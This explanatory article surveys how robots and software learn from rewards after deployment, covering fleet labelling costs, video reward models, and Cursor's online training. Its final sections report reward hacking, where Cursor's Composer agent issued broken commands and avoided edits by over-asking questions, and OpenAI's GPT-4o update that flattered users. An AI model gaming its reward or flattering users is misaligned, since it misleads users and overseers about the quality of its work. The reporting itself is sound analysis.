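Operators also watched some of the episodes and took control when the robot made a mistake. RECAP marks all these corrections as high-advantage movements, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues note that corrections help with large mistakes but less with details such as speed. The reward encourages speed because every extra step subtracts a point.

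The tests of RECAP used a robot with two arms and three cameras. The tasks were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a wider range of laundry, making a double espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. People judged whether each test episode had succeeded. Compared with the policy before this training, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on the varied laundry and the espresso, and cut the failure rate by more than half. It also increased successes per hour on the other tasks.

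People can also change what counts as success without writing new code. In one test setup, a T-shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar faced up.

The labels were only a small part of the human work. The policy had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and each task needed further demonstrations before practice began.

### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

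RECAP collects a batch of episodes before it retrains the policy. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated a single policy continuously while 16 two-armed AgiBot robots used it. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four usually took three to five minutes each: making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes.

The reward was 1 at the last step of a successful episode and 0 at every other step. The method spreads this reward back to earlier steps with the kind of update shown earlier for Q-learning, which moves each estimate toward the estimate for a later situation. The policy chooses its movements in one-second chunks of 30 steps, so a four-minute episode has 240 chunks. If each update carries information back by one chunk, it takes at least 240 rounds of updates for a success to affect the estimate for the first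 chunk.

Wang, Li and colleagues therefore let each update look ten chunks ahead when they trained on stored recordings of the long tasks, which reduces the minimum to 24 rounds. They returned to one chunk once the robots were practising, because the value estimates were already useful and a longer stretch could mix the policy's movements with an operator's corrections.

The discount factor also has to suit such long episodes. They used γ = 0.9999, so a success 7,200 steps away is worth 0.49 at the start. With γ = 0.99, which works well for short tasks, it would be worth almost nothing.

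In one successful tea-making episode, the estimated value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 as the robot completed the steps. In a failed one, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 and then stopped. So the policy received information about its progress during the episode, although the reward came only at the end.

The method also learns a range of possible values for each situation instead of a single value. This helps when the same situation can lead to success or failure, because a single value can hide rare successes. Using a single value lowered the final score on the long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78.

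### What the score of 0.95 means

Wang, Li and colleagues first trained the policy offline, on stored recordings. They then trained it online for four hours while the robots practised, using about 60 robot-hours of new experience. The table compares the results with those of two other methods, RECAP and imitation with corrections.

| Training method | Restocking tasks (success rate) | Long tasks (step score) | Average of all eight |
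|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, offline | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, online | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The average of 0.95 combines two kinds of measurement, so it is not a success rate. Each restocking episode counts as either a success or a failure. For the long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1 point if it succeeded, half a point if it had a minor flaw or needed a second try, and 0 if it failed.

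A step score can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. Suppose a task has six steps, each scored 0 or 1, and the average score is 0.9. If the robot fails all six steps in every failed episode, it completes the task 90% of the time. If it fails just one step in each failed episode, it completes the task only 40% of the time. The step score still shows that the policy improved, but a café owner would want to know how often the robot successfully serves a cup of tea.

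The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome labels. Imitation with corrections had about as much new experience as the online method but could not learn from failures. The online method also started from a better policy, which had trained on hundreds of hours of additional recordings.

### Where the labels came from

Wang, Li and colleagues mention success and failure labels but don't say who or what assigned them during training. The operators could have done it, since they watched the robots and took over when necessary.

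For most of the stored recordings, nobody had to judge each episode. Of the 652.5 hours, 336.6 were demonstrations, which all counted as successes. Another 187.9 hours showed people deliberately exploring ways the tasks could go wrong, and all of these counted as failures. Only the remaining 128 hours, recorded while earlier policies controlled the robots, contained both successes and failures.

The online training probably needed several hundred labels. In a separate eight-hour run, the 16 robots completed 1,604 episodes, or about 12.5 per robot-hour. At that rate, 60 robot-hours produce about 750 episodes. One person spending 20 seconds on each label would need just over four hours to label them all, and so could almost keep up with the fleet.

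### Ninety-six robots packing phones

A larger fleet needs many more labels. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues at AgiBot, Tsinghua University and Infinigence AI trained up to 96 robots at once. The longest task was packing a phone with its case, manual, cable and charger. Operators labelled every episode, watched for safety problems and reset the scene, but did not demonstrate or correct any movements during this training.

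The method has no value function. It trains the policy to copy movements from successful episodes. After a failure, a program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the episode ended, finds similar moments in successful episodes, and makes the policy train on them more often. If the lid topples over, for example, the policy trains more on movements that put the lid on properly.

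Correct outcome labels are not enough to guarantee improvement, which also depends on what the policy practises. The policy started with a success rate of 79.2%. After training with 16 robots, it reached 86.7% with selective practice but fell to 64.2% when it copied all successful movements equally often.

The number of robots also made a large difference. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet provided more labelled episodes. Yu and colleagues report the number of episodes for the 96-robot run. The other episode counts in the table are estimates that assume the same number of episodes per robot.

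| Robots in training | Labelled episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 0 | 79.2% |
| 4 | about 410 | 50.8% |
| 8 | about 820 | 70.8% |
| 16 | about 1,640 | 86.7% |
| 32 | about 3,280 | 92.5% |
| 64 | about 6,560 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 9,834 | 98.3% |

Training with four or eight robots made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not have produced enough varied successes to cover the situations in which the policy failed. Above 16 robots, the success rate continued to rise, but more slowly. They tested each policy 120 times, and the policies trained with 64 and 96 robots differed by only four successes, which could be due to chance.

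The tests ran on two robots that had not been used in training, so the improvement carried over to other robots of the same model, which may differ slightly in their motors and calibration.

Yu and colleagues also report that their method beat RECAP on phone packing, 98.3% to 75.0%, but their method had 9,834 new episodes and their version of RECAP had only 458. With four robots and roughly as many new episodes as RECAP, their method reached 50.8%. This second comparison isn't fair either, because RECAP also reused earlier recordings and received some new corrections, but it suggests that the advantage depends heavily on having thousands of labels.

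### The expert work that came first

Operators had already raised the success rate on phone packing from 1.7% to 79.2% by taking over when the robots made mistakes. Across all five tasks in the study, the average success rate was 36.3% with demonstrations alone, 81.0% after corrections, and 97.3% after training on the robots' own experience.

For phone packing, the operators' corrections produced 978 stored episodes. If each lasted two and a half minutes, the recordings total about 41 hours, and people were in control for 58% of that time. The work took longer than that because the researchers stored only successful episodes.

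More corrections did not always help. Training on corrections produced a success rate of 65.0% with eight robots and 67.5% with 16. The rate reached 79.2% only when the researchers combined the recordings from several such runs. On a stool-assembly task, doubling the fleet from eight to 16 robots lowered the success rate from 80.0% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues think the operators may not have been able to keep up with so many robots.

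The operators' skill also varied. When six of them packed phones by controlling the robot themselves, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95% and averaged 75%. RECAP's assumption that every correction is good may therefore be wrong for less skilled operators, though they may still be able to tell whether the robot packed a phone correctly.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of people who have to label at any time is

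people = robots × (time per label ÷ time per episode)

Suppose 96 robots each finish an episode every four minutes, including pauses, for a total of 1,440 episodes an hour. If each label takes 20 seconds, eight people have to label without a break to keep up (96 × 20/240 = 8).

The robots in the phone-packing run worked at almost exactly this rate, finishing 9,834 episodes in 6.88 hours, or about 1,430 an hour. Labelling them at 20 seconds each would have taken 55 hours of work in a single day. Yu and colleagues don't report how many operators took part or how long a label took.

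The result depends strongly on the time per label. If an operator already knows the outcome and only has to press a button, a label might take five seconds, and two people could keep up. But someone who sees only the closed phone box can't tell whether the charger is in the right compartment. Under the stricter rules of the final tests, a robot failed if it did the steps in the wrong order or made no progress for more than eight seconds, so a labeller would have to follow the whole episode, on video or in person.

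Resets may take more work than labels. Before each attempt, the box has to be open and empty, with the phone in its lid and the accessories in their places. If a reset takes 30 seconds, 1,430 resets an hour require another 12 people. With the eight labellers, that is 20 people for 96 robots, or about one person for every five robots.

All 96 robots stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. Outside that hour, an average of 65 robots were moving at any time. Faults accounted for 1.3% of robot time, so most of the others were probably waiting between episodes for a label or a reset.

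The person who resets the scene between attempts can often label the results too. For example, an operator who unpacks a box for the robot's next attempt can see what is inside and record the result with little extra effort. Once the robot no longer needs someone to reset the scene, a person has to spend time on it solely to label the results.

### Cheaper than steering, but still tied to the fleet

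Yu and colleagues present their results as evidence that a fleet can keep improving without a matching increase in expert supervision. Labelling an episode does take much less work than steering the robot through it. An operator steering a robot through phone packing has to concentrate for two to three minutes and needs practice with the controls. Labelling takes perhaps 20 seconds and much less skill, and one person can label episodes from several robots in turn.

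The number of labels still grows with the amount of experience. Going from 16 to 96 robots required six times as many labels and resets. A company can't avoid this work by labelling only a sample, because the method uses only labelled episodes. If the operators had labelled one episode in six, the 96 robots would have supplied about as much training data as 16 robots with every episode labelled.

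Labelling can also take more time in total than correcting the robot. At 20 seconds each, the 9,834 labels took more hours than the 978 stored correction episodes lasted. The labels raised the success rate by only 19 points, compared with 77 for the corrections. However, the last failures are usually the hardest to remove, and going from 79.2% to 98.3% means that the robot fails about once in 60 attempts instead of once in five.

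A company doesn't have to label the results of every robot it sells. If a thousand robots pack the same phone in the same way, 96 of them can practise under supervision and the others can receive the finished policy. The amount of labelling then grows with the number of tasks and changes that require new training, such as a new phone model with a different box. A large fleet also spreads the cost of each training run over more robots.

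This works only if the customers' sites are similar enough. If every site has different objects or furniture, each may need its own labelled episodes, so the labelling work again grows with the number of sites.

### From the training site to the customer

The 96 robots worked at one site, with operators nearby and a dedicated connection to six cloud servers. A typical phone-packing episode produced 1.58 gigabytes of data, so the whole run produced roughly 15 terabytes. Few customers have such a connection, and some would not want to send that much video off their premises. The robots were all the same model, and each policy did only one task.

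Wang, Li and colleagues tested restocking under more varied conditions, changing the products, clutter, shelves and instructions to represent different stores. But operators still watched the robots and could intervene, and the researchers acknowledge that their training method does not explicitly account for safety.

Amin and colleagues tested their policy in conditions closer to ordinary use. It made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These demonstrations show that the trained policy can work outside the laboratory, but not that a customer could supply the labels to train it further.

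*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of Google mobile robots that learned to sort waste in office buildings. Office workers produce new waste every day, so nobody has to put the old waste back for the next attempt. But someone or something still has to check whether each item ended up in the right bin.

Many other jobs provide their own resets. A packing line supplies the next empty box, and a household supplies more laundry. Nobody has to reset the task after a success, though someone may have to clean up after a failure. Workers who already inspect the finished boxes could label the results as part of their job.

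In a private home, the owner is usually the only person who can judge the result. A model that judges video could do this instead, but without one the robot can learn only from the attempts its owner labels. In the phone-packing run, each robot produced about a hundred attempts in a day.

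## General models that judge robot video

A general reward model scores progress or success on many tasks from video and a written instruction. The same model could score a household robot on folding laundry and loading a dishwasher, without anyone writing a formula, training a classifier or labeling each attempt. Such models are the strongest answer to the objection that rewards don't scale. But they help only if their scores are accurate on tasks and in places their developers never saw, and remain accurate while a policy is trained to increase them.

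### Counting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a model to estimate how far a robot is from finishing its task. They started with PaLI, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Using recordings of people steering robots, they trained it to predict the person's next movement and the "steps-to-go", the number of steps left until the robot has carried out the instruction. The correct answers come from the recordings. For example, if the robot reaches its goal after 60 steps, the image at step 20 has 40 steps to go.

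The model gives a probability for each possible number of steps, and the average of these numbers is its estimate, d. The reward for a movement is the fall in this estimate:

r = d(before the movement) − d(after the movement)

Suppose the instruction is to move a blue block to a red one, and the model estimates that 30 steps remain. If a good push lowers the estimate to 27, the reward is +3. If the next push knocks the block away and raises the estimate to 40, the reward is −13. The system also counts the task as done and ends the episode when the estimate, d, falls below a threshold of a few steps.

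The estimates can respond to small events. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to push a peg into a socket. When the socket began to slip from the left gripper, the predictions immediately spread over a wide range of recovery times, even though the slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views.

This reward is closely related to the safe bonuses described by Murphy, which cancel when a robot moves forward and then back. With V = −d, it can be rewritten as

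r = (1 − γ)V(s′) + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is a safe bonus. The rest is a penalty for being far from the goal. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Ghasemipour and colleagues used, the penalty is a tenth of a point for each remaining step. The policy therefore gets the most reward by quickly reaching situations from which the people in the recordings soon finished, so it can become faster than those people. In a small navigation example, every recording took a detour through five waypoints, but the trained policy learned to go almost straight to the target.

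The value function in Amin and colleagues' RECAP also predicts the remaining steps, but a person must judge every new episode. Here, a frozen copy of the model scores the new episodes, while a second copy acts as the policy and learns from the scores.

### One supervisor for three or four robots

In the main test on real robots, arms pushed coloured blocks around a table. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran it three times, twice with three robots and once with four. Each run took about 20 hours, spread over five days. The success rate rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%, although practice increased the number of recorded episodes of this kind by only about 3%.

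More demonstrations would have been a poor substitute. Two of the runs started from policies trained on 20% of the available demonstrations and one from a policy trained on 80%, but their starting success rates were almost the same.

One person supervised all the robots and gave no labels. The supervisor put blocks back when they fell off a table and shuffled the blocks on any table that had gone three to five minutes without a shuffle. With four robots and a shuffle every five minutes, that is 48 shuffles an hour, so the supervisor could not have looked after many more robots. The task also needs fewer resets than most, because the next instruction can start from wherever the blocks are.

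Ghasemipour and colleagues then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana. Neither the policy nor the reward model had seen a banana in the robot recordings, and bananas are awkward to push because they rotate. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%. The policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

The reward model's earlier training on images and text from the web was essential. In simulation, rewards from a model trained only on the robot recordings hardly improved the policy when there were few recordings. The full model, trained on real tables, also provided rewards for practice in a simulated version, where the success rate rose from about 22% to 59%. This reverses the usual move from simulation to reality, but it still tests whether the rewards remain useful under a distribution shift.

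The method uses computing instead of human labelling. Scoring the episodes took four of Google's TPU chips and detecting success took another four, in addition to the hardware that trained the policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues finished the project in April 2024, and later reward models start from stronger vision-language models.

### What the steps-to-go model could not do

In the peg task, success required pushing the peg all the way to the end of the socket, which was out of view of every camera. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore added a bonus when the simulator reported that the peg was fully in. A real robot would need a sensor for this, because even a better vision model couldn't tell from the images.

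The recordings also mostly show people doing the task competently, so the model has little basis for estimating how long it would take to recover from a situation that no person got into. A policy that explores will get into such situations.

Beyond a certain point, further practice lowered the success rate, and the researchers suspect that the policy was over-optimising the predicted reward. As with Julian and colleagues' grasping robot, somebody has to measure actual success to know when to stop training.

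### Four approaches from 2026

*RoboReward* and three later systems differ mainly in how they learn to recognise failure. RoboReward outputs a score from 1 to 5. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain in *ROBOMETER* (2026) that RoboReward's developers trained a vision-language model on recordings from many robots and created artificial failures by changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failed attempt when the instruction asks for a spoon.

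Liang and colleagues trained their own model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people. For a successful recording, the progress label rises steadily from 0 to 1. Failed attempts are harder to label, because progress may go up and down and nobody has marked where. Robometer avoids this problem by learning to choose which of two videos better carries out a given instruction. The right answer is clear when one video shows a success and the other a failure, or when one shows a different task. Playing part of a successful video backwards also creates a failed example, because the robot appears to undo its work.

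*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model without extra training. It shows the model the video so far, along with a statement that the robot has completed the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". This avoids asking for a percentage, which many models answer badly. On 150 successful episodes, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The probability was low even with the right instruction, but the gap was wide enough to be informative.

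Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, added human preferences. They worked with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google policy whose weights users can't see or change. Users can only submit training data and receive a tuned policy. The reward model for their humanoid robot took four steps:

1. For each task, the researchers write a description, a list of milestones with scores, and a list of visible failures that force the score to 0.
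2. An expert watches 100 pairs of episodes and marks the better one in each pair.
3. The language model GPT-5.5 scores the images of each episode 12 times. The researchers keep the set of scores that best fits the expert's choices.
4. A smaller vision-language model learns to reproduce the selected scores, and then scores all new episodes.

The system compares each short stretch of movement with stretches from other episodes that began in a similar-looking situation. It marks the best 30% as positive and the rest as negative, and the policy trains on both, much as in RECAP. A failed episode can therefore still contribute positive examples.

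The selection in step 3 almost guarantees agreement with the expert on those 100 pairs. With 12 sets of scores for each episode, a pair has 144 combinations, and the selection needs only one that ranks the expert's choice higher. Even with random scores, fewer than one pair in two million would have none. Agreement on these pairs is therefore no evidence that the scores are accurate. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues don't report how often the finished model agrees with the expert on new pairs.

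| Approach | Training of the reward model | Output | Main accuracy figure | Real robot trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Robot recordings, some with changed instructions | Score from 1 to 5 | Ranking score of 0.50 | Success rose from 20% to 55% |
| Robometer | Over a million recordings, including failures | Progress, success, and the better of two videos | Ranking score of 0.64 | Success rose from 20% to 85% |
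| TOPReward | None | Probability of "True" | Time correlation of 0.94 | Weighted imitation only |
| CLIFT | GPT-5.5 scores selected with 100 human comparisons | Score for each image | None reported | Success rose from 53% to 96% on the hardest task |

The accuracy figures come from different tests. Liang and colleagues measured both ranking scores, and TOPReward reports the time correlation. The robot results also come from different tasks, except those for RoboReward and Robometer, which share the same tasks.

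### What tests on recordings measure

The time correlation measures how closely the order of a model's scores matches the order in which the images were taken. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers use it because it needs only successful recordings, without human labels. But a program that counted the images and ignored their content would also score 1. Chen, Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone does not show whether a model understood the instruction.

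The ranking score is more demanding. It measures how well the model orders failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. A model that orders every pair correctly scores 1, and one that orders them at random scores about 0. If there are no ties, Robometer's score of 0.64 means it orders 82% of pairs correctly, and RoboReward's 0.50 means it orders 75% correctly.

A model can score well on time correlation and badly on ranking. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer only to predict progress in successful recordings. Its time correlation was 0.93, almost the same as the full model's 0.94, but its ranking score was 0.31 instead of 0.64. Training on comparisons raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. A reward has to be higher for good attempts than for bad ones, so the ranking score better reflects how useful a model is for training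 a policy.

The figures also depend heavily on who ran the test. On Chen, Harrison and colleagues' recordings, TOPReward had a time correlation of 0.94 and Robometer 0.86. On Liang and colleagues' recordings, Robometer had 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40. The two teams used different videos and slightly different formulas, and TOPReward is sensitive to how the question is formatted. Each method scored higher in its own developers' test, so neither result is much evidence of how well the models would do on a customer's robot.

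Another test suggests that training on local examples can help a great deal. Robometer's ranking score was 0.44 on a collection of robot failures and corrections that it had not trained on. After training on this collection, which has about 11,000 recordings, it scored about 0.80. Few customers have that many recordings of their own, and collecting them for each site would bring back the work that a general model was supposed to avoid.

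### Training a policy against the scores

A policy can exploit a general model's mistakes, as it can a single-task classifier's, even if those mistakes were rare in the recordings. Suppose a robot picks up the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 recordings, and the reward model labels all 20 as successes but labels the other 980 correctly. Its accuracy is 98%. If the wrong object is easier to reach, the policy may learn to pick it up every time, and the reward model will then be wrong in every episode.

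Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a robot arm's policy on a pick-and-place task, once with rewards from Robometer and once from RoboReward. They also used each reward model to detect when the arm had succeeded. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. The episode then ended early, and the policy trained on the mistake as if it were a success.

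Up to 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. The researchers tested each policy only 20 times, so a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in twelve. The difference was clearer on a two-stage task, where Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70% and RoboReward left it at 20%. The RoboReward results come from a competing team, and RoboReward's own developers might have set it up differently.

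In an independent comparison, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *Large Reward Models*) fine-tuned the same policy in simulation with several reward models, including their own. The policy succeeded in 55.6% of attempts before training. With the simulator's exact reward, it reached 60.7%, so even a perfect reward model could have added only about five points. With their own progress model, it reached 58.9%. The table shows the other models' results next to their scores on Liang and colleagues' recordings.

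| Reward model | Time correlation | Ranking score | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 57.4% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.88 | 0.47 | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 | 51.1% |

RoboReward did far better than chance on the recordings, but the policy trained on its scores ended slightly worse than it started. The differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each model, so another run might change the order. TOPReward's result is the most striking because its developers had found it better than Robometer at tracking progress and distinguishing successes from failures.

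Tests on recordings are still useful for rejecting poor models. In the table, a higher ranking score goes with a better policy. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern on two simulated tasks, where versions of Robometer that ranked recordings better also trained policies faster. Policies also don't always find a weakness in the model to exploit. When Wu and colleagues checked their progress model against the simulator, it distinguished good from bad situations better on the trained policy's episodes than on the original policy's. But the run was short and the gain was modest, and a longer run might have turned out differently.

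Errors in the model's progress score do less harm if a person decides whether each episode succeeded and the score is used only for a bonus along the way, designed so that it doesn't change which policy is best. A wrong score can still slow learning, and a person still has to label every episode.

### Scoring recordings instead of training online

A more cautious method is to have the model score a fixed set of recordings, then train the policy to imitate the higher-scoring ones more often. The policy can't search for new ways to raise the score because it never acts while the model is scoring.

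Chen, Harrison and colleagues used TOPReward in this way on six tasks with an inexpensive arm. They collected 50 demonstrations per task and gave more weight to movements that were followed by a rise in the score. The arm earned partial credit for each part of a task it completed. Over ten attempts at each task, ordinary imitation earned 28.7 of 60 points, while weighted imitation earned 40.7 and did better on every task.

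Wrong scores can still do harm. Wu and colleagues had a policy make 60 attempts at each of four real tasks. They scored the attempts, duplicated the best, discarded the worst and trained the policy on the resulting set. They did this with their own progress model and again with Qwen3-VL, the general vision-language model on which theirs was based.

| Task | Before | Scored by Qwen3-VL | Scored by the specialised model |
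|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

With the same instructions and procedure, Qwen3-VL's scores produced a nearly perfect policy for the tissue, but reduced successes on the drawer from 28 to 11 in 60 attempts, a drop too large to be luck. On recordings, the specialised model was only moderately better. Its average error in estimating progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30, compared with 0.38 for Qwen3-VL. A user who saw only these averages would not have expected the specialised model to help with the drawer and Qwen3-VL to make it much worse.

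A few dozen labelled attempts before and after training would reveal a drop of that size, but the user would need them for each task, because the result on the tissue task doesn't predict the result on the drawer task.

### The work left for people

The reward models replaced most of the labelling, but people still had to do all the resetting. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, people intervened only to put the objects back after each attempt. For the 96 phone-packing robots, a perfect reward model would replace the estimated eight labellers, but the twelve people who reset the scenes would still be needed.

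CLIFT needed the most preparation. For each task, operators recorded two hours of demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the milestones and failure rules. The expert made 100 comparisons in total across the three tasks, which would take less than two hours at a minute each. Then the robot made 100 attempts per task in each round, and before every attempt the objects had to be returned to one of a few fixed layouts.

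Two rounds of training raised the humanoid's success rate from 93% to 100% on packing a box, from 70% to 98% on inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and from 53% to 96% on passing a plate between its hands. A simpler version, which kept only the 30% of episodes with the highest total scores, reached about 84% on the plate task. Training and testing used the same few layouts, so these results don't show how the robot would do with the objects in other places.

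Chen, Srikanth and colleagues also recorded whether each attempt succeeded, to calculate success rates, so they already had an outcome label for all 600 training episodes. They trained the policy on the model's scores instead, because these also distinguish clean movements from clumsy ones and good moments from bad ones within an episode. They did not train another policy on the outcome labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a reward model.

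Liang and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison on a real robot. They trained policies for two tasks on a mixture of good and poor recordings, using either Robometer's scores or a sparse reward for success. On each task, the policy trained with Robometer's scores succeeded about 2.4 times as often as the best alternative. This is stronger evidence that a score at every step helps than that the model judges success as well as a person does. The policies also learned from stored recordings, so the experiment did not test the main danger, which is that a policy could learn to reach situations that the model misjudges.

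A general reward model would save more work where the task resets in the normal course of the job, as it does with household laundry. After the robot has trained on the model's scores, the owner would still have to check some of the shirts to see whether the robot is folding them better or has learned to leave them so that they only look folded on camera.

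## Software products that learn from their users

Some software products are the main exception to the claim that rewards are scarce after deployment. Their users provide rewards millions of times a day in the course of their normal work, in the environment where the policy has to perform, whereas the owner of a laundry robot has to check shirts specially to provide one. But these rewards measure users' immediate reactions, and a policy can learn to get good reactions without becoming more useful.

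### Accepting or ignoring a line of code

Cursor is a program for writing code. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and they can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company keeps training this model on users' reactions. All the figures on Cursor's products come from the company.

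The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. It often makes no suggestion, and Cursor doesn't report how many suggestions users see. If only one request in a hundred led to a visible suggestion, users would still judge 4 million suggestions a day. By comparison, the 96 phone-packing robots received 9,834 labels from their operators in a day.

In the simplified version that Cursor published, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

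0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The policy therefore maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Engineers can choose a different threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. For a threshold of 15%, the rewards would be 0.85 and −0.15.

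Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the weights θ to increase the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is its reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy makes that suggestion. The gradient of log π points toward weights that make the suggestion more likely. Multiplying this gradient by 0.75 moves the weights in that direction, while multiplying by −0.25 moves them a shorter distance the other way.

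The average E is taken over suggestions made by the current policy. After an update, the stored reactions are to the previous version's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the policy again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows at most 12 to 16 rounds a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. For the same amount of coding, the new one would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the improvement would then come from interrupting users less. Cursor doesn't report the original acceptance rate or explain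 how it made the comparison.

Code completion suits this kind of training unusually well. Each suggestion is a complete episode, the programmer's next keystroke starts another one, and a bad suggestion distracts the programmer only briefly. However, a policy could exploit the simplified reward by splitting one long edit into ten short suggestions and receiving ten rewards for the same work. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

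### A coding agent trained on live use

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Programmers' computers are fairly easy to simulate, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the people directing the agent are much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids having to simulate them.

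Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version on benchmarks and releases it only if the results show no significant decline. Each round takes about five hours.

Cursor measured the outcome with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are small, and Cursor doesn't report the number of users or a margin of error.

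Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first was to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued a command that could not run, such as a malformed request to read a file. A discarded example has no reward, so it can't directly make any response more likely. But negative rewards make ordinary failures less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, responses with broken commands can become more common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

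The second hack exploited the part of the reward that depended on edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes the right choice, but the reward did not discourage Composer from continuing to ask, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Earning 0 for doing nothing makes sense for Tab, because silence is often the best response, but users ask an agent to do something.

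Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to hide, because users trying to get work done notice when the agent avoids it. That is probably true of an agent that refuses to edit code, but users' scrutiny offers less protection when they like the behaviour.

### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were skewed towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

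The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the ratings as one of several probable causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

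A small change in weighting can change which answer scores higher. OpenAI has not published its weights, but suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval is given a weight of 0.3 and added to the main reward, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

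Several checks before the release failed to stop it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

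The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the reward, it relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. If people approve of flattery during training, they will probably approve of it in the test too. The expert testers' doubts did not depend on whether users were pleased, and those doubts were the only warning sign OpenAI reports from before the release.

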